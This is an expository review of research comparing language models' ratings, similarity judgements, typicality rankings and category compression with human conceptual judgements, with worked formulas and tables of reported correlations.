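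Psychologists distinguish two kinds of property that generics describe. "Dogs have four legs" describes a principled property, one that dogs have because they are dogs, so a three-legged dog is missing something. "Barns are red" describes a statistical property, which is merely common among barns, so a white barn isn't missing anything. The two sentences have the same grammar, and according to *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), no known language has a special marker for generics, let alone for each kind. Sandeep Prasada and other psychologists have therefore argued that people could not learn the distinction by association and must already be sensitive to it.

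In *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026) tested whether language models can recover the distinction between principled properties, which things have because of the kind of thing they are, and statistical properties, which are only common among them. They had 84 people rate 208 generic statements from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true), with and without an added "because" clause. "Airplanes have wings" scored 2.9, and "because they are airplanes, airplanes have wings" scored 2.6. The score for "airplanes have passengers" fell from 1.8 to 0.6 when the clause was added. The difference between the two kinds of property remained after the researchers controlled for how common people thought each property was.

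Cosine similarity was measured between the representations of a thing and a property in six older models, including BERT and GPT-2. "Airplanes" was closer to principled properties than to statistical ones, but this difference largely disappeared after controlling for prevalence. When asked for ratings in the same words used with people, GPT-3.5 barely distinguished the two kinds of property, while GPT-4 did so clearly. GPT-4's ratings of individual statements correlated with people's at 0.61.

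This undermines the claim that learning from associations could never produce the distinction. It is less clear that scale explains the difference between the older and newer models, because the researchers measured the older models' representations but asked the newer ones questions. GPT-4 also went through post-training, and its developer has not published its training text.

In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), Abassy, Feng and colleagues asked 12 models to rate how characteristic each property is of its kind, using 84 generics from Prasada's earlier work. All 12 rated principled properties higher than other properties. The hardest comparison was between statements like "ducks lay eggs", which is principled although only female ducks do it, and statements like "cars have radios". People judge the second group's properties slightly more common (74% against 69%), so a model that relied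 on prevalence would rate that group higher. Seven models rated the first group as more characteristic, even after controlling for each model's own prevalence estimates. The other five showed no reliable difference.

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Abassy and colleagues summarise the earlier one as finding that models largely fail, which is true of most models it tested but not of GPT-4. Size alone does not explain their own results, since two models with about 7 billion parameters passed and one with 70 billion did not. Their test was also easier in one respect, because the question defined "characteristic". It therefore measured whether a model could apply the distinction once it was defined, whereas the "because" question required the model to recognise the distinction without a definition. With only 12 statements in each group, some of the five failures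 may be due to chance.

### When a generic sounds right

Whether people accept a generic also depends on cue validity, which is how strongly a property indicates the kind. A mane is good evidence that an animal is a lion, but being male is not. Ryu and colleagues found in 2022 that people's acceptance of generics about properties roughly follows this rule:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

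Here A is acceptability from −3 to +3, P is prevalence from 0 to 100, and C is cue validity from −3 to +3. If 10% of a kind's members have a property, raising C from 0 to 2 moves acceptability from −1.41 to 0.71, turning rejection into mild acceptance. At 90%, the same change raises acceptability by only about half a point.

Abassy and colleagues found that models tend to combine prevalence and cue validity as people do, though less clearly. The models' ratings depended most on whether they judged a statement factually accurate, but they still rejected up to a quarter of the statements they judged accurate. People similarly reject "humans are over three years old", although it is true of nearly everyone.

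The researchers also measured the probability that six of the models assigned to each property as a continuation of the sentence, without asking for a judgement. These probabilities correlated with people's acceptance ratings at only 0.39 to 0.46, compared with 0.51 to 0.84 for the same models' answers. One likely reason is reporting bias, because a sentence's probability also depends on how often people write such things. A model's answer to a question can therefore be closer to human judgement than the probabilities it assigns to text.

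On one point the models seem to give human concerns less weight than theories of human judgement predict. People accept "mosquitoes carry malaria" even though only a few mosquitoes do. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie proposed that people need less evidence for a generic statement like this when the property is dangerous or otherwise striking. All 12 models rated the striking properties as more alarming, but this did little to make them accept the statements. The contrast with people is uncertain, however, because Abassy and colleagues had no human answers to their question about strikingness. A 2026 study by Hermans and colleagues also found that danger affected people's judgements only when a property was neither rare nor very common.

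## Comparing models' ratings and similarity judgements with people's

Psychologists have long asked people to rate words and to judge which things are alike, and they publish the average answers, called norms. Researchers can give a language model the same instructions and calculate how closely its answers match people's. The tests cover thousands of concepts, and most of the tests measure structure, such as which concepts are similar and how strongly each has a given quality.

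### Ratings on eighteen scales

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used two sets of human word ratings. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated 5,553 English words on qualities such as how good or bad the thing named is (valence), how exciting it is (arousal) and how easy it is to picture. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 words on how much they experience the thing named through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of five body parts. The two sets share 4,442 words. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini on seven Glasgow scales and all eleven Lancaster ones.

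The researchers had to make one change to the instructions because the model, when asked how much it experienced something through smell or movement, kept replying that it had no biological body. They instead asked how much "human beings" experience it, so the model had to predict people's experience rather than report its own.

GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for valence, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm. For arousal, the scale closest to salience, the figure was only 0.64. Xu and colleagues then compared the models with individuals. For each scale, they tested whether a model agreed with a person less than another person did. This table gives the number of scales on which they found no reliable shortfall:

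| Model | Non-sensorimotor (7 scales) | Senses (6 scales) | Actions (5 scales) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

This test is lenient because one person's ratings include quirks and mistakes, whereas a model that has learned from millions of writers may give something closer to an average. Its ratings can then match each person's more closely than people's ratings match one another's, as GPT-4's did on valence. The models' failures on the senses and actions are therefore more informative than their successes elsewhere. Sample size does not explain these failures, because Xu and colleagues had 22,730 pairs of people for each Glasgow scale but fewer than 200 for each Lancaster scale, which made a shortfall easier to detect on the Glasgow scales, where the models did well.

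Representational similarity analysis, which compares words on several scales at once, gave a similar result. By this measure, "pasta" can be closer to "noodles" than to "roses" even though people associate all three with a smell. For the Google models, agreement with people was more than 0.2 lower on both the senses and actions than on the other features. For the OpenAI models, it was about 0.2 lower on actions but only about 0.02 lower on the senses.

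Xu and colleagues suggest that people may rarely write about movements, or that learning about movements may require a body. The first explanation fits what is known about reporting bias, since few writers mention using a hand to pick up a cup. The results do not show which explanation is right.

The researchers also checked whether the agreement depended on their choice of norms and words. They repeated the comparison with other published norms for the scales on which the models had done well. GPT-4's correlation for valence was 0.88 on the new norms, and most other results also held up, but Gemini's correlation for arousal fell from 0.66 to 0.15. The overall pattern changed little when they controlled for how concrete each word was.

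### Pitch, colour and taste

Another study found much better agreement about the senses. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two sensations are. Instead of playing a tone or showing a colour, they described it in text, for example by its frequency or by the six-character code that web designers use for colours. They averaged ten ratings for each pair and compared the averages with people's. These are the highest correlations that they report for each domain:

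| Domain | Model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because two halves of the human group agreed with each other at only 0.63, compared with 0.95 for pitch.

The models' ratings also followed patterns found in people's. Notes generally sound less alike the further apart they are, but Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as especially alike. The models' similarity ratings likewise fell with distance and then jumped at twelve semitones, which is one octave. Marjieh and colleagues used the ratings to place items as points in space, with similar items close together. GPT-3's ratings of pitch produced a spiral that completes one turn per octave, and GPT-4's ratings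 of colour produced the colour wheel. Psychologists had already found both shapes in human judgements.

A model could work out some of this by arithmetic, since a note an octave higher has twice the frequency. But when the researchers replaced the colour codes with ordinary colour names, the correlation fell only from 0.84 to 0.79. When they shifted each note by a tenth of a semitone, so that its frequency no longer appeared in a table of standard notes, GPT-4's correlation rose slightly, to 0.95. They suggest that the exact frequencies had led the models to exaggerate the octave effect, as a system that had learned about octaves from books on music might.

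They also tested where models draw the boundaries between colours. People and models chose a name from a list of 15 for each of 330 colours. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement, GPT-4 scored 0.59 against English speakers, while two groups of English speakers scored 0.73 against each other. GPT-4 called 46 of the colours turquoise, while people called 15 turquoise. When the test was in Russian, which has separate basic words for light and dark blue, GPT-4 also separated them but drew the boundary in a different place, calling 33 colours light blue and 18 dark blue, compared with 26 and 29 for Russian speakers.

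These results conflict less with Xu and colleagues' than the two papers' titles suggest, because the tasks and the scoring differed. Marjieh and colleagues asked how two sensations within one sense are related, which people write a lot about, for instance in music lessons and paint catalogues. Xu and colleagues asked how large a part each sense plays in people's experience of thousands of things. A model could know that crimson resembles scarlet but have little basis for estimating how much people experience an accordion through their torso. Marjieh and colleagues also compared averages, and GPT-4 did fairly well on some of Xu and colleagues' sensory scales, such as touch, when those were scored on averages too. The lower correlations for taste and timbre suggest that text is a weaker guide to some senses even for similarity judgements.

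### Choosing the odd one out

Rating scales measure only the qualities a researcher thought to ask about, whereas the odd-one-out task lets participants choose which qualities to compare. A participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two, so whether two objects are paired depends on the third. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them when the third object is a table, because both are food, but not when it is wine, because milk and wine have more in common.

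*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares people's and models' similarity judgements of 1,854 everyday objects, which make 1.06 billion possible sets of three. In earlier research, 12,340 people judged 4.7 million of these sets. Du and colleagues collected the same number of judgements from each of two models. GPT-3.5 received the objects' names with short descriptions, while Gemini Pro Vision, a multimodal model that processes images as well as text, received photographs.

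An algorithm then worked backwards from the choices to the qualities that could explain them. It gives each object a score of zero or more on every dimension. To get the similarity s of two objects, it multiplies their scores on each dimension and adds up the results. The probability that someone pairs objects i and j, and so leaves out k, is

P(i and j) = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)]

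Suppose there are two dimensions, food and drink. A tomato scores 1.5 on food and 0 on drink, milk and wine score 1.5 on both, and a table scores 0 on both. The similarity of tomato and milk is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, and the table has a similarity of 0 to each. The probability of pairing tomato with milk is exp(2.25) / [exp(2.25) + 1 + 1], or 0.83. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a similarity of 4.5, and the probability of pairing tomato with milk falls to 0.09, even though the scores for tomato and milk stay the same.

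The algorithm starts with random scores and adjusts them until they predict the choices well. It also penalises large scores, so each object ends up with only a few high ones, which usually lets people see what a dimension stands for. Earlier research had found 66 dimensions in the human choices, so Du and colleagues also kept 66 for each model.

Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated with a human dimension at more than 0.4. Dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport appeared in both models and in people. People also had dimensions for white, red and black, and for shapes such as tubes and grids, but GPT-3.5 had no such dimensions for colour or shape. Gemini had some for shape and arrangement, such as roundness and "many small things", but none for particular colours. The models had separate dimensions for vegetables, livestock and headwear, which people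 seem to cover with broader ones.

Part of this difference may come from the materials. People judged photographs, which show that an object is red even when its name may not. Du and colleagues found that describing the particular image made a model's choices more like people's. But Gemini was given photographs and still had no dimension for red, so missing information is not the whole explanation. People also seem to take more into account. Explaining nearly all of the predictable part of their choices took 7 to 13 dimensions per object, compared with 3 to 8 for GPT-3.5 and 2 to 10 for Gemini.

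The same scores can sort objects into categories, by assigning each object to the category whose average is closest. With 18 categories, such as furniture and weapons, this method put 87% of objects in the right category using people's scores, 83% using GPT-3.5's and 78% using Gemini's, where chance was about 10%. Gemini matched more of the human dimensions than GPT-3.5 did, but its scores were slightly worse for sorting objects into these categories.

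### Whether pictures help

Xu and colleagues also found signs that training on images makes a model's ratings more like people's. GPT-4, which was trained on text and images, gave ratings closer to people's than GPT-3.5, which was trained on text alone. Its advantage tended to be larger on scales more closely related to vision. How closely a scale relates to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's advantage over PaLM.

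This is weak evidence about the effect of images, because each pair of models differed in many other ways. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that processes only text, did about as well as GPT-4. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on the earlier models about as much for pitch (0.16) as for colour (0.15), and pictures are unlikely to teach a model about pitch. GPT-4 agreed with people slightly less when it saw the colours (0.77) than when it read their names (0.79).

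*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison, which tested 77 open models on 128 of the same everyday objects. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two items was more similar to a third. Models trained on images did no better than the rest, and slightly worse after adjusting for model size and other properties. However, few of the models were multimodal, and all the questions were in words. Pictures probably help when a judgement depends on how a particular object looks, as in Du and colleagues' task, but there is little sign that they make a model's judgements about words more like people's.

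The strongest predictor of agreement in that study was instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Post-training may reorganise what a model has learned from predicting text, or it may just make the model better at answering the question. It is hard to distinguish these explanations by comparing answers.

### Results from newer models

The main studies used models from 2024 or earlier. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, taste, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's, against an estimated noise ceiling of 0.87, and larger models generally did better. The two Gemma 3 models that the researchers studied most closely were still weak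 on the sensory scales.

Progress on odd-one-out judgements is less clear. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, by E, Du and colleagues (2026), tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model that processes images, on 453,642 sets of photographs. Guessing would match 33% of people's choices, and the noise ceiling is 69%. The models matched 37% to 41% when they had to answer immediately, and the largest did worst. Writing out their reasoning first raised this to 52% to 55%, and the largest did best. The same model's agreement with people can therefore be slightly or well above chance, depending on how the researcher asks.

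E and colleagues then trained the models on human choices, each paired with a written explanation based on the dimension that seemed to have decided it. This raised agreement to about 57%, still 12 points below the ceiling. Simply telling the smallest model which dimension mattered lowered its score from 53% to 49%. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) instead predicted people's choices from a model's internal representations, but these predictions also fell short of the ceiling.

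Studdiford and colleagues found that several open models agreed with people better than GPT-5.4 did, despite scoring much lower on a standard reasoning test. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, also did notably well, so a method can score fairly high on this task without being as sophisticated as a modern language model.

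*CogGym* (2026) compares models with people on a much wider range of cognitive tasks, most of which are not about concepts. On the tasks presented as text, Claude Opus 4.7's answers accounted for 55% of the variation in people's average answers, and the older GPT-4o's for 52%, compared with a human reference figure of 93%. Like the other results, this suggests that agreement with people has improved much more slowly than models' abilities in mathematics or programming.

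### From matching answers to matching concepts

A model might give the same answers as people because it has seen their answers. The Glasgow and Lancaster norms are public, so they may be in the training data. Researchers have also deliberately trained models on such norms, as in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026), which used the Lancaster ratings of 39,710 words. Xu and colleagues' checks with other norms do not rule out that the models had seen the answers, because those norms were public too.

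Memorisation is unlikely to explain all of the models' agreement with people. The Lancaster Norms are as easy to find as the Glasgow Norms, yet the models did much worse on them. Marjieh and colleagues collected their human judgements of pitch and consonants for the study itself, so these could not have been in the training data. GPT-4 still agreed with them almost as well as people agreed with one another.

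A model could predict how people would answer without organising its own knowledge the way they do. Someone who has never played chess can read that players value a bishop at about three pawns and repeat this without being able to use it in a game. One way to test this is to check whether the qualities a model rates correctly also appear when nobody asks about them.

Chlapanis and colleagues used language models to repeat two studies in which people listed whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the responses into types, such as sensations and actions, emotions and inner states, social matters, and associations with other words. They tested whether the mix of types varied from word to word as it did for people. No model's average correlation exceeded 0.38 in either study, whereas the estimated human ceilings were 0.97 and 0.92. The models listed more word associations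 and fewer feelings than people did. On 93 words used in both rating and listing tests, models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing.

One of the two studies used people's responses to German words, which may have lowered its correlations, but the other found the same gap in English. Larger models did not reliably do better. Models without post-training did moderately better, so part of the gap may come from training models to be helpful assistants, which could favour definitions over feelings. Listing also measures something different from rating. A person who lists "awe" for "art" shows that awe came to mind first, which reflects how prominent the association is more than how the concept is structured. The models appear to represent the connection between art and emotion but to give it less prominence than people do.

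Du and colleagues found another gap between models' answers and their internal representations. They compared two open models' similarity judgements with the distances between the same objects in the models' internal representations. The correlation was 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL's judgements matched people's much better than its internal distances did (0.70 against 0.42). Its answers alone would therefore have made its representations seem more like people's than they were, at least in the layer the researchers measured.

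A model's answers can also understate what it has learned. In *To Words and Beyond*, Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate how memorable sentences are, then compared the ratings with how well people recognised sentences they had already seen. People nearly always remembered "Does olive oil work for tanning?" and often failed to remember "We want to make it better." The models' ratings were essentially unrelated to these results. But after training on just 625 examples, the models accounted for 45% to 49% of the variation in memorability among the remaining sentences, more than the researchers could explain from the sentences' distinctiveness and the memorability and frequency of their words. The models had probably learned something relevant to memorability from text but did not use it when asked directly.

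People are not good at predicting which sentences are memorable either. Their guesses correlated at only 0.24 with what people actually remembered. A model that learned from such guesses would learn little about memory, so when people misjudge what stands out to them, a model could agree with their judgements and still be wrong.

Nearly all the high correlations in this research are with averages, which can hide large differences between people. For *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people to arrange 100 photographs on a screen by similarity, and to do the same with captions describing them. The average arrangements of the photographs and captions correlated at 0.78, but when the researchers compared individuals, the correlation was 0.16. Some of that drop is noise, because one person's arrangement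 is a rough measurement, but some probably reflects real differences in how people group scenes.

*CogGym* therefore also measures how much the spread of a model's answers differs from the spread of people's. On text tasks the difference was 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 0.05 for the human reference and 0.28 for random answers. This comparison is more demanding than a correlation with the average, and odd-one-out studies could use it too. Suppose half of a group sorted photographs by place and the other half by what was happening in them. The average would mix the two, and a model that matched it perfectly would sort the photographs differently from everyone in the group.

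## Category structure: typical members and compression

Odd-one-out choices show which objects people group together, but not which members of a group they consider its best examples. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch began collecting such judgements in the 1970s, asking people how well things like robins and penguins fitted their idea of a bird. Researchers have since used her ratings to test whether language models organise the members of a category as people do. They have also taken up her idea that categories compress information. Two recent studies of this seem to conflict, as one concludes that models compress more efficiently than people and the other that they compress in much the same way.

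### What typical members have in common

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested Wittgenstein's idea that overlapping resemblances link the members of a category. Many philosophers and psychologists had assumed instead that a category has a defining rule and that everything satisfying it belongs equally. They took 20 objects from each of six categories, such as vehicles and fruit, and gave 400 students a minute and a half per object to list its characteristics. A characteristic earned one point for every object in the category that had it, and an object's score was the sum of its characteristics' points. Wheels add a lot to a car's score because many other vehicles have them too.

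These scores closely matched other people's ratings of how typical each object was, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) had 36 characteristics in common, while the five least typical (horse, blimp, skates, wheelbarrow and elevator) had two. Typical members were also less likely to be prominent members of another category. Rosch and Mervis suggest that typical vehicles are the ones that come to mind, which is why people mistakenly feel sure that all vehicles share many features.

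Typicality affects more than ratings and how quickly people recognise a category's members. Rosch reports in *Principles of Categorization* that children learn typical members earlier, and that people asked to list a category's members start with typical ones. Typicality also affects which words can replace one another. In a sentence about twenty or so birds perching on telephone wires and twittering, "sparrows" can replace "birds", but "turkeys" sounds ludicrous.

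Rosch also found that people agree about typicality even for categories whose boundaries they dispute. *Nature of Categories*, a chapter in an open textbook, describes an experiment in which the same people answered questions like "Is an olive a fruit?" more than once. They changed their answers about borderline items up to 22% of the time. A model should therefore not be expected to reproduce a human boundary exactly.

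Rosch used "prototype" as shorthand for a pattern in people's judgements about which members of a category are most typical. Many kinds of mental processes could produce that pattern, and she warned against imagining a single ideal bird stored in the mind. A model could likewise rank birds by typicality as people do without storing anything like an ideal bird.

### Sorting a thousand words

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three classic sets of human judgements, two by Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They then extracted representations of the items from more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They could not include closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude because the method required access to the models' internal numbers.

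The researchers used an algorithm called k-means to infer category boundaries from each model. It starts with as many centre points as there are human categories, assigns every item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its items, and repeats until the groups settle. The algorithm does not use people's category assignments. The researchers scored the match between its groups and the human categories with adjusted mutual information, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

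The score in each model's best layer averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, an early model with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Size made no consistent difference in English, but larger models did better on machine translations of the words into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. The researchers suggest that only the larger models had seen enough text in those languages.

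A score of 0.55 is well above chance, and a perfect score might not be desirable because the human lists include doubtful members, such as a bat among Rosch's birds and a squash among her fruit. A model that grouped the bat with the mammals would score lower. The scores for the models' input layers, where each word has the same list of numbers in every context, are harder to trust. The main text gives an average of about 0.45, but no score in the detailed table exceeds 0.29. That table also has negative values for a measure that cannot be negative, so some of its columns may be mislabeled.

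Shani and colleagues also tracked one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 snapshots of its training. Its agreement with human categories rose from almost nothing to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, then rose only slowly. Meanwhile, the layer that best matched human categories moved from near the end of the network towards the middle. A model therefore seems to learn broad categories from text early in training, which makes sense if knowing that a word names an animal or a tool helps with many predictions.

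### Distance from the word "bird"

The results for typicality were much weaker. Shani and colleagues describe measuring how close each item's representation is to that of its category's name, for example "robin" to "bird", and correlating this closeness with people's typicality ratings. These are some of the rank correlations for the input layer:

| Model | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 (449 items) |
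|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Most models that predict the next token had typicality correlations below 0.2. BERT, which learned by filling in missing words, reached 0.38, but only on the smallest set. That set has 48 items, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. Correlations were generally even lower in the layers that separated categories best, where BERT's fell to between −0.12 and 0.15. Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss most of their internal structure.

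This follows only if closeness to a category's name is a fair measure of typicality, which it probably is for people. Rosch and Mervis report a study in which 15 people per category rated the similarity of every pair of items, with the category's name included as an item. On a map made from these ratings, the name was in the middle, beside the most typical members. There is reason to expect something similar from text, because a typical member can appear in many of the same sentences as the category's name, as in the example of the sparrows on the wire.

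The measure is more doubtful for models, partly because a category's name can differ grammatically from the names of its members. People say "a chair" but not "a furniture", yet the researchers obtained contextual representations by putting both items and category names into the sentence "This is a …". A representation that helps a model predict the next word has to reflect such grammatical differences, which are unrelated to typicality. Words with several meanings are also a problem, since "orange" has the same list of numbers in the input layer whether it names the fruit or the colour.

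The ranking of the models is another reason for caution. Word2Vec, which dates from 2013, gives each word one fixed list of numbers, so everything it has learned about a robin is in that list. In Llama, the input list is only the starting point for dozens of later layers. The test probably suits Word2Vec better, since it is hard to believe that Word2Vec has a more human concept of a bird than a model with 70 billion parameters. Differences in how models split words into tokens do not seem to explain the gap, because Google's Gemma models split these words about as little as BERT does and still mostly score lower.

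A measure closer to Rosch and Mervis's would compare each item with the other members of its category instead of with the category's name. The captions of Shani and colleagues' tables describe a comparison with the centre of a group of items, which contradicts their main text. If the captions are right, the objections to using names do not apply, and the low correlations are stronger evidence that the models' geometry differs from human typicality.

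### Asking about typicality directly

*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier studies that measured typicality in models in other ways. In 2019, Heyman and Heyman found that fixed word representations explained human typicality ratings poorly. Misra and colleagues (2021) tested models on sentences such as "football is a sport" and found correlations with human ratings of 0.24 to 0.41. In 2024, Heyman and Heyman asked ChatGPT to rate typicality and found correlations of 0.60 to 0.64.

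Both the models and the methods changed, so the improvement cannot be credited to either alone. Still, the figure for ChatGPT shows that a model can contain a fair amount of information about typicality that measuring distances between words could easily miss. Some of its success may come from descriptions of Rosch's work in its training text, since robins and penguins are standard examples in psychology textbooks.

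Pedrotti and colleagues avoided that problem by collecting new data that no model could have seen. They also studied narrower categories, such as kinds of dog rather than kinds of animal. They asked 365 Italian speakers to name as many types as they could of everyday concepts, 187 in all. They collected 24,659 answers and kept the 1,696 types that at least a tenth of participants had named. They then ranked these types by availability, which is higher when more people name a type and name it sooner.

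Eight open models did the same task, and the researchers compared each model's five most available types of each concept with people's. Even the best model, Mistral's NeMo, matched only 24% of them on average. It did better on dogs, matching three of the five (German shepherd, golden retriever and Labrador) but listing beagle and Siberian husky instead of dachshund and chihuahua. Two groups of Italian speakers would not produce identical lists either, so not all of the remaining 76% is a difference between models and people.

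Some of the disagreement arose because the models invented types, rather than from differences over typicality. The researchers searched a large collection of Italian web text for every type the models produced, and found only 82% of those from the most reliable model, Llama 3.1 70B. That model apparently followed the pattern of real names such as "Douglas fir" when it produced "red California fir". It also produced a geranium with rosemary leaves. Such errors suggest that the model had learned how people form names for kinds of plants but not which plants exist.

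The models did better when they only had to choose. Given up to ten types that people had listed, most models picked the right concept out of 187 at least 93% of the time. Many Italian names for types include the concept, as "Christmas fir" does in English, which made the task easier. To test typicality, the researchers checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence about the most available type ("… is a type of glass") than to one about the least available. Llama 3.1 70B did so for 59% of concepts where people's availability scores for the two types were close and 70% where they were far apart, compared with 50% for guessing. The model therefore tracks which types come to mind first, but only weakly, at least when measured by sentence probability. With generics, too, such probabilities matched human judgements less well than models' answers to direct questions did.

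### The information bottleneck

Rosch argued that the task of a category system is to provide "maximum information with the least cognitive effort". Fine distinctions let people predict more about a thing, but every distinction takes effort to learn and use. She thought everyday words such as "chair" balance information and effort well. Chairs share many features, whereas pieces of furniture share few, and knowing that something is a kitchen chair adds little to knowing that it is a chair.

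The information bottleneck turns this trade-off into mathematics. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced it in 1999, and in 2018 Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues applied it to words for colours. A speaker has a meaning M in mind and chooses a word W. The listener uses the word to work out U, the state of the world that the speaker is describing. The best vocabulary is the one that makes this quantity as small as possible:

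F = I(M;W) − β · I(W;U)

I(M;W) is the vocabulary's complexity, the number of bits a word carries about exactly what the speaker had in mind. I(W;U) is its accuracy, the number of bits the word carries about what the listener wants to know. β sets how heavily accuracy is weighted against complexity.

Suppose four kinds of mushroom are equally common: brown and safe, white and safe, brown and poisonous, white and poisonous. The listener only wants to know whether a mushroom is safe, and β is 3.

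| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for all mushrooms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A word for brown ones and a word for white ones | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A word for safe ones and a word for poisonous ones | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Four words, one for each kind | 2 | 1 | −1 |

For a listener who cares about safety, the words for safe and poisonous mushrooms are best. Four words would convey just as much about safety but add one bit of complexity. For a painter who cared only about colour, the words for brown and white would be best. Whether a vocabulary is efficient depends on what counts as worth knowing, U, which researchers have to choose because the formula does not determine it.

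For colours, Zaslavsky and colleagues represented each meaning as a spread of probability around a point in a colour space designed to reflect human vision, so that confusing two similar shades counts as only a small error. The calculation gives more weight to meanings that people need to communicate more often. For any level of complexity, the theory gives a limit on how accurate a vocabulary can be, and colour words in more than a hundred languages come close to that limit. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) lists other areas to which linguists have applied the method, including pronouns, tense, and words for locations such as "here" and "there".

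### Whether models compress better than people

Shani and colleagues adapted this idea to their 1,049 items and reached a striking conclusion. Their models' groupings were more efficient than people's, which they take to mean that models pursue statistical compression while people preserve richer meanings. But they had no U, no outside standard of what was worth knowing. In place of accuracy they used distortion, which measures how spread out the members of each group are:

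L = I(X;C) + β · (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group)

Here I(X;C) is the information that an item's group C gives about which item X it is, and a lower L is better. With β set to 1, the k-means groups had a lower L than the human categories for every number of groups the researchers tried.

The distances were all measured inside the model, so grouping by them may not produce the categories people use. Suppose a model places four animals on a line that mostly reflects their size: a robin at 0, a bat at 1, an ostrich at 9 and a horse at 10. Grouping them by nearness puts the robin with the bat and the ostrich with the horse. Someone who knows some biology would group the two birds together and the two mammals together.

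| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| {robin, bat} and {ostrich, horse} | 1 bit | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| {robin, ostrich} and {bat, horse} | 1 bit | 20.25 | 21.25 |

In the grouping by nearness, the centres are at 0.5 and 9.5, and every animal is 0.5 from its centre, so the average squared distance is 0.25. In the biological grouping, the centres are at 4.5 and 5.5, and every animal is 4.5 from its centre, so the average squared distance is 20.25. Both groupings have two groups of two, so their complexity is the same. The biological grouping looks inefficient only because the animals' positions on the line do not represent biology.

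Real models use hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which certainly reflect more than size. But the comparison still favors the k-means groups over the human categories, because k-means works by reducing what the researchers call distortion. When its groups differ from the human categories, they will almost always be more compact in the model's own space. The agreement score of 0.55 had already shown that they differ, so the lower values of L add little. If researchers instead grouped items by people's similarity ratings and measured distances on the same ratings, the models' groups would probably look inefficient.

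The test also does not measure the richness of human concepts. Its human data consist of category labels and ratings of membership and typicality, which do not show how much people know about robins or how flexibly they use that knowledge. The researchers used k-means to group the models' representations, but a model may never divide them into separate groups itself.

Comparisons of L between models are also weak because L depends on scale. Doubling all the numbers a model uses to represent items would quadruple the distortion without changing which items are closest together. Among 13 models, L had no reliable relation to scores on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning (a correlation of −0.20), which is unsurprising given this dependence on scale. Shani and colleagues see this as a sign that compression and ability are separate, but it might equally mean that L is a poor measure of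 compression.

### Naming 330 colours

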